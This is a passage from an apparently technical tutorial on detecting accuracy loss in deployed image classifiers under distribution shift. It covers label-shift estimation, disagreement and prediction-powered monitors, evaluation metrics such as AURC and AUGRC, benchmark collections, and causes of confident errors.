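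Under concept shift, the images need not change. In an example from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), random corruption changes only the labels, so ATC would still estimate the old accuracy.

Recalibrating the classifier for the new images first does not avoid this problem. Moreo proves that a perfect method for calibrating a classifier on new data, estimating the new class frequencies or predicting the classifier's accuracy would also solve the other two tasks.

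The usual assumption is that P(Y | X) has not changed. Under this assumption, the operator can give more weight to the kinds of reference images that have become more common and calculate accuracy on the reweighted sample. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on such estimates relies on strong assumptions about where the change comes from, and studies the harder case in which the population changes and the data become faulty at the same time.

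### Working out new class frequencies from predicted labels

If only the class frequencies have changed, predicted labels are enough to estimate the new frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this black-box shift estimation and cite a 1966 forerunner in epidemiology.

Their motivating example is a pneumonia classifier that suddenly finds many more cases in winter. Suppose such a classifier has this confusion matrix, which shows how it labels the patients in each true class:

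| | Healthy patients | Patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted healthy | 90% | 30% |
| Predicted pneumonia | 10% | 70% |

In the reference sample, 10 percent of the patients had pneumonia. The classifier predicted it for 16 percent and was right 88 percent of the time. In January it predicts pneumonia for 40 percent. If h is the new share of healthy patients and s the share with pneumonia, then

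0.9h + 0.3s = 0.60

0.1h + 0.7s = 0.40

Solving these equations means inverting the matrix. Its determinant is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.60, so

h = (0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.50

s = (0.9 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.60) / 0.60 = 0.50

Half the patients have pneumonia, although the classifier diagnosed it in only 40 percent of all patients. Its new accuracy is 80 percent, the average of its 90 percent accuracy on patients without pneumonia and its 70 percent accuracy on patients with it.

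Lipton and colleagues assume that each class looks the same as before, that the training data contain every class that now occurs, and that the matrix is invertible. The classifier does not have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor one makes the result less precise. In the example, a one-point error in the share of patients predicted to have pneumonia changes s by 1.7 points. If the classifier predicted pneumonia for 60 percent of healthy patients instead of 10, the determinant would be 0.1 and the same error would change s by ten points. Inversion can also amplify small errors in the matrix itself (*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, 2022).

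An operator who receives all the probabilities can use them instead of the predicted labels. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes this version and an alternative based on maximum likelihood.

The assumption that each class looks the same matters a great deal. At least three different changes could raise the share of predicted pneumonia cases to 40 percent:

| What happened | Patients with pneumonia | Accuracy |
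|---|---|---|
| An outbreak, with each class looking as before | 50% | 80% |
| A different mix of scans, with each kind of scan as likely to show pneumonia as before | 20% | 75% |
| A faulty scanner that makes the network misread 37 percent of healthy patients | 10% | 64% |

For simplicity, the second row assumes that all scans with the same predicted label are of one kind. A prediction of pneumonia is then right 44 percent of the time, as in the reference sample. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases, one with changed class frequencies and one with a changed mix of images, to prove that no single method can be correct in both cases. Black-box shift estimation reports an outbreak in all three rows.

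A real shift can also have several causes. When Kalita and Singh tested networks on retinal scans, many wrong predictions stayed the same under small changes to the image. Correcting for the changed mix of classes closed only about 40 percent of the gap between the predictions' average stability and their accuracy.

### Disagreement among plausible models

Many different models can fit the same training data. If they disagree about a new image, at least one of them must be wrong, whereas agreement suggests that the training data probably determined the answer. A simple method based on this trains the same network twice from different random starting points and estimates the error rate as the share of images on which the two disagree. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Garg and colleagues found that this estimate was off by 6.6 points, compared with 3.9 for ATC with negative entropy.

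Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to raise an alarm rather than to estimate accuracy. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), has three stages:

1. **Train.** Replace the network's last layer with one that gives a probability distribution over logits for each image. Each draw from this distribution represents the output of one plausible model.
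2. **Set the threshold.** Take a random batch of held-out images and draw many sets of predictions for it. Find the set that disagrees most often with the average model and record its disagreement rate. Repeat this for many batches to learn the normal range.
3. **Monitor.** Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new images. Raise an alarm if it is above, for example, 90 percent of the recorded values.

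Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on two image collections on which accuracy was known to fall: CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, and Camelyon17, which contains lymph-node slides from different hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with batches of 10, 20 and 50 images at a false-alarm level of 10 percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
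|---|---|---|
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Detectron, which retrains models on the new images | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Black-box shift detection, which compares outputs | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% |

D3M performed about as well as Detectron and needs neither retraining nor the original training data once the network is in use. But its results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points for ten Camelyon17 images. Comparing outputs barely beat chance on CIFAR-10.1, even with 50 images.

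The researchers also tested D3M on harmless changes. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths, then monitored it on records from later half-years. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the drop.

D3M requires training the network with the special last layer, so it is not an output-only monitor. It also assumes that disagreement grows when accuracy falls. Zang and colleagues criticize two-model methods because models with the same training data and design may make the same mistakes, which disagreement cannot reveal. D3M's plausible models are even more alike, since they share everything except the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that most draws agree with the average model, and add randomness to the predictions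 to compensate.

### What a few true labels add

Labeling a small random sample of the new images makes most of these assumptions unnecessary. In the factory example, inspecting 20 random parts would usually be enough to distinguish dye from corrosion, which no number of entropies could do. A classifier with 80 percent accuracy gets at least 14 of the 20 right 91 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent of the time for one with 50 percent accuracy.

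Labeling a random sample also gives a confidence interval for the error rate that is valid whatever caused the shift. If the network misclassifies 40 of 200 labeled images, the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 26 percent. Li and colleagues recommend checking estimates against a small labeled sample after a severe shift, when the relationship between confidence and correctness may have changed.

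Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring*, show that unchecked outputs can give misleading estimates of accuracy. They applied a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 to images from STL-10. The network's mean confidence gave an estimated accuracy of 93 percent, and the share of images with entropy below a threshold gave 72 percent. Measured accuracy was between 60 and 66 percent in all 100 random samples, each containing a tenth of the images.

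Smaller samples gave less precise estimates. When Shao and colleagues labeled a random 1 percent of the images, their accuracy estimates ranged from 53 to 74 percent. They did better by training a second network to classify each prediction as right or wrong from its softmax probabilities, then retraining that network on 1 percent of the new images, chosen for high entropy. This method estimated an accuracy of 63 percent, but it does not guarantee that the estimate is correct.

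**Prediction-powered risk monitoring** combines a few true labels with many model-made ones and does provide a guarantee. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the remaining images, then correct for its mistakes:

estimated error = A + (B − C)

- A is the error rate on the unlabeled images, judged by the second model's labels.
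- B is the error rate on the labeled images, judged by the true labels.
- C is the error rate on those same labeled images, judged by the second model's labels.

Suppose the second model disagrees with the classifier on 14 percent of 1,500 unlabeled images. On 100 labeled images, it disagrees with the classifier on 12 percent, but the classifier is wrong on 20 percent. The disagreement rate there is eight points below the error rate, so the estimated error rate is 14 + (20 − 12) = 22 percent. This estimate is correct on average however bad the second model is. A good second model makes it more precise, because the disagreement and error rates on the labeled images then rise and fall together, so their difference varies less by chance. The full method multiplies both disagreement rates by a weight, learned from earlier data, that reduces the influence of a poor second model.

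The monitor tracks the average error since it started. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the reference error plus a tolerance chosen by the operator. As with the betting tests for entropy, the limit on false alarms covers the monitor's whole lifetime, but an alarm here means that accuracy has fallen, not just that the outputs have changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-32, gradually adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. Each step supplied one image with a true label and 15 without, and a much deeper ResNet provided the model-made labels. They allowed a fairly high false-alarm risk of 25 percent. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method without true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

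The model-made labels therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth, from 200 steps to 160. This is a useful but modest gain, and most of the benefit came from the true labels. The average also includes all the good results from before the noise, which slows detection.

An operator without a second model can use the classifier's own predictions as the model-made labels. Counting errors against these labels would always give zero, so Zhang and colleagues measured the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities and the label, which is larger for less confident predictions. With this measure, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

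The guarantee requires the labeled images to be a random sample of the stream. Images sent for human review because their entropy exceeds a threshold are a poor substitute, since they contain too many errors and leave out the errors made with confidence. To match the experiment, the operator would have to have one in every 16 images labeled, chosen at random, even when the entropy is low.

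## Testing a monitor against distribution shift

Labelling data from a live stream is expensive, but an operator can do some testing of a monitor before the classifier goes into use. Researchers have published labelled collections of altered or unusual images. If the classifier covers the same classes, the operator can run the whole system on these images and count the errors that the monitor misses. The results may not carry over to other kinds of shift.

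### Running the test

1. Choose the score and its settings, such as a temperature, using labeled images from normal operation.
2. Set the threshold on a separate reference sample from the same source.
3. Run the classifier and monitor on normal test images to get a baseline.
4. Run them, with nothing changed, on each type and severity of shift.
5. For each set of images, record accuracy, coverage, selective risk and the AUROC for errors.

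Adjusting the threshold on the shifted images uses labels that the operator won't have when a real shift occurs. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) therefore fixed every setting on ordinary ImageNet photographs before testing on 77 shifted sets.

Each step also needs its own images. Gogulapati divided CIFAR-10 into six non-overlapping parts, including separate parts for fitting combined scores, certifying thresholds and final testing. Corrupted collections need extra care because they contain many versions of each photograph. CIFAR-10-C, for example, has 750,000 images made from 10,000 photographs. If one version of a photograph is used to set the threshold and another appears in the test, the two samples are not independent.

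Pooling different shifts can make a useless score look good. For example, a classifier might get 5 of 100 clean images wrong and 80 of 100 badly blurred ones. A score of 0.1 for every clean image and 0.9 for every blurred one has an AUROC of 0.5 within each group, but 0.88 on all 200 images, because most errors are on blurred images and most correct predictions are on clean ones.

Pooling can also make a good score look poor. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks errors perfectly within every group but gives some whole groups higher values than others. With 15 equally common groups, and errors making up half of each group, the score's pooled AUROC is only 0.53.

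They then checked how much the mix matters for MSP, entropy, the margin and energy by applying 15 types of corruption at three severities to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50's error rate ranged from 24.7 percent under a mild change in brightness to 93.0 percent under severe impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into specks.

The four scores form six pairs, which gives 18 comparisons over the three severities. In 14 of these, the same score did better on every type of corruption in one group of photographs. The researchers then searched a second group of photographs for a mix of corruptions that would reverse each of these 14 results. Ten held for every possible mix, three were inconclusive, and one, between the margin and energy at the highest severity, reversed by at least 0.05. A pooled AUROC is therefore often a fair guide to which of these scores is better.

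### What the standard collections contain

| Collection | Contents |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of artificial corruption, each at five severities |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation photographs with the same types and severities |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs of ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes |
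| ObjectNet | Household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds |

The 15 corruptions belong to four families: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and snow) and digital effects (such as heavy compression). Software adds them, so a tester can increase one type step by step without changing the correct label. In real use, several things may change at once, such as when a fogged lens coincides with darker scenes or different objects. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover some of this variety but have no severity scale.

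ImageNet-A is a special case because its creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. A similar network will classify few of them correctly, so its results partly reflect this selection.

The first four collections contain only classes that the classifier knows. Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's, so a test of ordinary errors should leave out the other 200. A test with unseen classes measures whether a score can tell where an image came from, rather than whether it can detect ordinary errors. In a common version, researchers mix CIFAR-10 test images with SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and check whether the score ranks the house numbers as more suspect.

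Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that the usual unseen-class test counts a misclassified CIFAR-10 photograph as a normal image, so a monitor loses points for flagging it. They recommend leaving such photographs out.

Correctly classified images can cause a similar problem. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so uncertainty about the label is reasonable. When *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared only these photographs with images of new classes, output scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.6. An unseen-class test counts high entropy on a photograph of a desk with a lamp and a keyboard as a mistake, even though it is a sensible warning that the classifier may pick the wrong label.

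### Summarizing all thresholds in one number

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted predictions at every level of coverage. A good score keeps the curve low until the monitor has accepted nearly everything. The area under the curve, or AURC, is its average height. To calculate it, sort the N predictions from least to most suspect and let R_k be the error rate among the first k:

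AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

A lower AURC is better. *When should we trust the annotation?* notes that a random order gives, on average, an AURC equal to the classifier's error rate. If several predictions have the same score, Gogulapati averages over all the ways of ordering them, so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which the computer stored the images.

AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the score. If one of five predictions is wrong and the score ranks it last, the error rates after accepting one to five predictions in ranked order are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, so AURC is 0.04. If two are wrong and the score ranks both last, the rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC is 0.13. AURC more than triples even though the ranking is perfect in both cases. Someone comparing a monitor's AURC on clean and corrupted images could therefore mistake a drop in the classifier's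 accuracy for a worse score.

Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking with the same number of errors, so it is zero in both examples. Shin and Kim use it as their main measure because they consider it comparable between networks of different accuracy. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, disagree, and a short calculation supports them. In a large test set with error rate e, a random order has an excess AURC of about

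−(1 − e) ln(1 − e)

The excess AURC of a random ranking changes with the error rate, from 0.09 at 10 percent to 0.31 at 40 percent and 0.15 at 95 percent. Shin and Kim's results show the effect of this. The excess AURC of MSP on a ResNet-50 was nearly the same on ImageNet-R (0.127) as on ImageNet-A (0.130), but its AUROC was 0.82 on ImageNet-R and 0.55 on ImageNet-A.

AURC also gives very confident errors a lot of weight. An error ranked first raises every R_k, especially the earliest ones. Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, which divides the number of accepted errors by all N predictions instead of by the number accepted. The table shows the effect of changing the rank of a single error among five predictions.

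| Place of the error | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (least suspect) | 0.457 | 0.417 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.08 |
| Last (most suspect) | 0.040 | 0 | 0.04 |

Moving the error from second place to first adds 0.20 to AURC, while moving it from last place to fourth adds 0.05. Either move adds 0.04 to AUGRC.

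Ambiguous or mislabelled test images can change which method scores better. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One had a more accurate classifier and ranked its errors better, but its AURC was worse. This was largely because of a few of its most confident errors, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels.

For large samples, AUGRC follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

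AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)² / 2

A classifier with 90 percent accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.014. If a shift lowers accuracy to 60 percent without affecting the AUROC, AUGRC rises to 0.104. It would be 0.08 even with a perfect ranking, so most of the increase comes from the classifier.

The formula also implies that AUGRC and AUROC always rank scores in the same order for one classifier on one set of images, because accuracy is fixed. AUGRC is worth calculating when a method changes the network, because the two rankings can then differ. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which improves AUROC even though the whole system makes more mistakes. An output-only monitor can't change the network, so reporting AUROC and accuracy together is enough to compare its scores.

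### How much worse the ranking gets

Tests of this kind usually follow *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with increasing severity. Calibration worsened along with accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images helped much less on corrupted ones.

The table shows recent ranking results from Shin and Kim, given as the AUROC of MSP for detecting errors in three CNNs. Each ImageNet-C row is an average over the corruptions in one family and all five severities.

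| Images | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet-C, noise | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.847 |
| ImageNet-C, blur | 0.828 | 0.849 | 0.826 |
| ImageNet-C, weather | 0.849 | 0.863 | 0.839 |
| ImageNet-C, digital | 0.845 | 0.853 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.824 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| ObjectNet | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.554 | 0.698 | 0.624 |

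Artificial corruption lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05 in every family. Renditions and ObjectNet's unusual views lowered it slightly more. ImageNet-A was by far the hardest, especially for the ResNet-50, as expected from how its creators chose the photographs.

The losses were larger on small images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.875 on clean images to 0.832 with weather effects and 0.710 with noise. For a larger CNN, WideResNet-28-10, it fell from 0.885 to 0.675 with noise. Choosing the network with the higher AUROC on clean images would therefore have been the wrong choice for a noisy camera.

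Averages over five severities can conceal a steep fall at the highest one, which is another reason to test severities separately.

### Whether simple scores are still hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues used their FD-Shifts benchmark to compare methods from several research areas that had previously used separate tests. The benchmark covers six image datasets and four kinds of shift: artificial corruption, new subtypes of familiar classes, new image sources such as other hospitals, and new classes. The researchers trained most networks five times. The table shows results for their CNNs, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

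| Test images | MSP | Entropy | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 5.62 | 5.59 | 6.38 |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 70.2 | 77.0 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 308 | 312 |
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes | 230 | 234 | 233 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 69.5 | 69.9 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers | 429 | 427 | 421 |

The three scores in each row come from the same classifier, so differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison between them. Entropy was close to MSP except on CIFAR-100, where it was clearly worse. The largest logit did better only when the test included house numbers.

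No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across all the tests, though some did much better on particular datasets. ConfidNet adds a trained component to the network to estimate the probability of the correct class. Its AURC on unshifted tissue slides was 5.0, compared with 10.1 for MSP, but on unshifted wildlife photographs it was 143, compared with 62 for MSP.

One of the strongest baselines runs the network 50 times with parts of it switched off at random and averages the probabilities. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images this reduced AURC from 93.0 to 81.4, although some of the gain came from better classification. The method needs access to the network's internals as well as its outputs, so a customer who rents a classifier can't use it.

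The ranking of the methods depends partly on the measure. When Traub and colleagues reran the benchmark with AUGRC, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of the six unshifted test sets. Small differences in the original ranking are therefore hard to trust, though no new method was best everywhere.

More recent tests support the finding for scores that need only the output. Shin and Kim tested five networks, three CNNs and two transformers, on 77 shifted sets each. By excess AURC, DOCTOR did at least as well as MSP in 64 of the 385 combinations, and GEN did so in 12. The table gives the average AUROC over the 77 sets for two of the CNNs.

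| Score | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| DOCTOR | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| GEN | 0.815 | 0.803 |
| Largest logit | 0.808 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.760 | 0.675 |

GEN beat MSP on some sets, including ImageNet-R with EfficientNet-B4 (0.827 against 0.813). Shin and Kim's own method improved slightly on MSP by adding information from activations. The case for MSP as the default output-only monitor therefore extends to shifted images.

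### Catching a faulty comparison

A new method can appear to beat MSP because of an error in testing MSP. Readers can often spot this by comparing the reported MSP score with MSP scores from similar classifiers.

In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) trains a second network to detect a ResNet-50's errors from its activations. The method treats the activations as signals and analyzes their frequencies. On CIFAR-10, it had an average AUROC of 79.0 percent over three training runs, compared with 50.5 percent for MSP and 52.9 percent for energy. Arunan concludes that activations contain information about errors that the output lacks.

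An AUROC of 50.5 percent would mean that MSP was practically useless on this network, which classified 94 percent of images correctly. Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.7 percent for MSP on a CNN with almost the same accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel found about 93 percent, and Gogulapati about 92. Arunan attributes the low baselines to the difficulty of the task, since correct and incorrect predictions come from the same data, but the other studies had the same difficulty.

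The gap is too large to be due to chance. On a test set with 1,000 images and 60 errors, the AUROC of a useless score typically varies by about 4 percentage points around 50, while the gap here is more than 40 points.

Rounding is a more plausible suspect in general, because a computer may store many high probabilities as exactly 1 and lose their order. Jaeger and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10:

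| Precision of the calculation | MSP's AUROC, CNN | MSP's AUROC, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.0% | 69.3% |
| 32-bit | 93.7% | 85.9% |
| 64-bit | 93.7% | 94.9% |

Even at the usual 32-bit precision, rounding badly damaged the baseline for the vision transformer, so a new method could easily seem to beat it. But rounding lowered the CNN's baseline by less than two points, so it is unlikely to explain the 50.5 percent on a ResNet-50.

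Another baseline's result also suggests a problem. A score based on distances between activations had an AUROC of 32.7 percent, so it usually ranked correct predictions as more suspect than errors. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 67.3 percent. A reversed sign wouldn't explain the MSP result, because 50.5 percent would only become 49.5.

Arunan's own method has problems too. Its three runs scored 50.0, 90.9 and 96.2 percent, so one failed completely and the average of 79.0 percent is not close to any of them. Removing the frequency analysis from the run that scored 90.9 percent raised its score to 95.8 percent. Arunan warns that the two versions trained for different lengths of time, but the result gives little support to the claim that it is the frequency patterns that reveal the errors.

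The direct evidence for those patterns is also weak. The frequency measure was 1.9 percent higher for errors than for correct predictions, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If both groups followed normal distributions, this measure alone would have an AUROC of about 55 percent. The difference is statistically significant because the sample was large, but the measure would be of little use for identifying individual errors.

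The detector was also trained on errors from the validation set, and the test errors came from the same set. If training and testing shared images, the detector may have partly memorized them.

This comparison gives no good reason to think MSP fails on CIFAR-10, and it suggests that the new method is unreliable to train. The results don't show what went wrong with the baseline, which could be mismatched labels, a programming error or an unusual choice of test images. They also don't show that activations are useless for detecting errors. The best run's 96.2 percent might hold up, but it can't be compared directly with 93.7 percent from a different network. The simplest check would be to recalculate MSP from the saved logits and labels with independent code.

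### What a report on a monitor must state

- What the classifier returned (logits, all probabilities or only the top few) and the precision of the numbers.
- The network's design, how its developers trained it, if known, and its accuracy on every test set.
- The formula for the score, its settings and the images used to choose them.
- Which images served each purpose, and whether versions of the same photograph appeared in more than one part.
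- The threshold, the target error rate, the certified upper bound and the observed error rate, as four separate numbers.
- Accuracy, coverage, selective risk and error AUROC for each type and severity of shift. A pooled figure should come with the exact mix of images behind it.
- Results for unseen classes, separate from those for familiar classes, with an explanation of how the test treated misclassified familiar images.
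- The result for MSP on the same predictions, and an explanation if it differs greatly from published results for similar classifiers.
- The number of errors in each test set and the result of every training run, with margins of error that count photographs rather than corrupted copies.
- The number of alarms to expect in normal use and the share that will flag real errors.

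## Confident errors that output entropy does not reveal

Even a good entropy monitor accepts some errors; Gogulapati's accepted about a quarter of them. A stricter threshold would catch more, but mainly those with somewhat raised entropy. An error with near-zero entropy has about the same entropy as the classifier's most confident correct predictions, so a monitor would have to reject nearly everything to catch it. Such errors have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

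### Logits that grow far from the training data

Many CNNs use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, each logit is a sum of pixel values multiplied by fixed weights, which makes it a linear function of the image. A different image may set different units to zero. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of possible images into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one.

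Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to prove that such networks can become almost certain about meaningless inputs. Suppose someone multiplies every pixel value by a growing factor α. The image moves outward in a straight line, crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region for good. In that region, the gap between the logits of two classes is

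gap = αs + c

where s and c are constants. Unless s is exactly zero, the gap grows without limit.

With two classes, the leading class has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. A gap of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995 and an entropy of 0.0005 nats. If c is small, multiplying the pixel values by ten raises the gap from 1 to about 10, although the image contains no new evidence for either class. Temperature scaling with T = 10 brings the gap back to about 1, but another tenfold increase in the pixel values raises it to about 10 again.

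Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image cannot move outward without limit. The theorem explains how entropy can fall to zero on a meaningless input, but not how often this happens in use.

Hein and colleagues also scaled up images of random noise until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1, which takes most pixel values far outside the valid range. After they clipped the values back into the range, 99.9 percent of the images still had an MSP above 0.95. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88 percent of the values to the maximum, much as severe overexposure does in a camera. But the experiment used only noise, so it does not show how the network would treat overexposed photographs.

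Without scaling, the network's average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was less extreme, at 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise, compared with 0.95 on ordinary test images.

To reduce this overconfidence, the researchers trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes on noise images, including nearby variations chosen to make it confident. This reduced the share of clipped images with an MSP above 0.95 from 99.9 to 3.4 percent, and the average MSP on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, without making the classifier less accurate. However, the average MSP on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.76. A customer who rents the classifier can't retrain it, but a monitor with access to the input images can still flag those with an unusual share of pixels at maximum brightness.

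### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Entropy can be high for a familiar image and low for an unfamiliar one, as the example of the dog and the unknown object showed. Similarly, a digit classifier's entropy is high for a blurred digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, but may be near zero for a letter that happens to resemble one digit much more than the others. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had an average MSP of 0.82 on handwritten letters.

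| Image shown to a digit classifier | Entropy | Does it belong to a new class? | Is the prediction likely to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 4 | Low | No | No |
| A digit between 4 and 9 | High | No | About half the time |
| A letter that resembles a 4 | Low | Yes | Always |
| A scribble that resembles no digit | High | Yes | Always |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this mismatch is a basic flaw in using ordinary classifiers for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The softmax function divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves none for inputs outside them. During training, a network learns only the features that separate its own classes, so a network trained to distinguish cars from trucks need not learn how either differs from a dog.

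A small CNN trained on only two CIFAR-10 classes, one of them trucks, confidently classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks. Its maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs) on dogs were distributed almost exactly like those on real trucks, so no threshold on MSP or entropy could have separated the two.

Larger networks have the same problem. On photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, every output score tested did about as well as guessing. In a test of 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images, an MSP threshold set to accept 95 percent of ImageNet photographs also accepted 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar images on average. A very large transformer, first trained on internet images, still accepted 56 percent of the hardest collection.

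Several proposed remedies have weaknesses of their own:

- **Reading activations** fails when the network has not learned the relevant features. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced nearly the same features for dogs as for cats, and a distance score on those features had an AUROC of only 0.537.
- **Comparing many plausible models** measures uncertainty about which model is right. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, this became less useful for detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew, because the plausible models came to agree.
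- **Adding a class for "none of these"** requires examples that resemble what will turn up later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
- **Training the network to be uncertain about other images** improved OOD detection on most collections. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on images of known classes from changed conditions.

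This criticism matters much less for a monitor meant to detect errors. If a network has an even chance of reading a 4 as a 9, that is a good reason to have a person check the digit, whether or not it is unfamiliar. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) cite Chow's rule as a reason to use MSP for rejecting errors, and find that OOD scores do poorly at this task.

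That defense applies only to images of known classes. Entropy correctly indicates whether an error is likely in three rows of the table, but not in the row for the letter that resembles a 4. Any digit the classifier outputs for that letter is wrong, and its probabilities cannot reflect this because they are conditional on the image being a digit. An operator therefore needs to know how often new classes will occur. The problem may hardly matter for an inspection camera that photographs only two kinds of part, but a wildlife camera can photograph any passing animal, so it needs a check other than entropy.

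### Misleading cues learned in training

A classifier can also be confident for the wrong reason on images of classes it knows. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) collects examples from earlier work. One network recognized wolves by the snow behind them, and another recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. A pneumonia classifier relied on X-ray markers that differed between hospitals and were correlated with pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

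*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why this produces confident errors. If most wolves in the training set stand in snow, a network can classify most of the images correctly and confidently from the snow alone. The training loss on those images is then close to zero, so further training on them does little to teach the network what a wolf looks like. It tends to memorize the few wolves without snow. When it is later shown a husky in snow, it labels the husky a wolf as confidently as it labeled the wolves in snow.

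Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested this with ResNet-18 networks that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. They varied the share of training birds that appeared against their usual background, water or land. They then showed the networks landscapes without birds, as well as unrelated images such as house numbers. The table shows how many of these images the energy score accepted with its threshold set to accept 95 percent of bird pictures.

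| Training birds on their usual background | Landscapes without birds accepted | Unrelated images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 74% | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% |

At 50 percent, the background doesn't help predict the type of bird, so the cue can't explain why 60 percent of the empty landscapes passed. The rise to 74 percent is uncertain because the results varied by about 12 points between training runs. The rise in the last column is clearer. On average, the networks also classified 94 percent of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 81 percent of the empty land scenes as landbirds, which is direct evidence that they used the background.

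MSP did no better than energy. At the 70 percent setting, it accepted 75 percent of the empty landscapes. Entropy would have given the same result because there were only two classes. An activation-based distance score accepted fewer than 1 percent of the unrelated images, but 69 percent of the empty landscapes.

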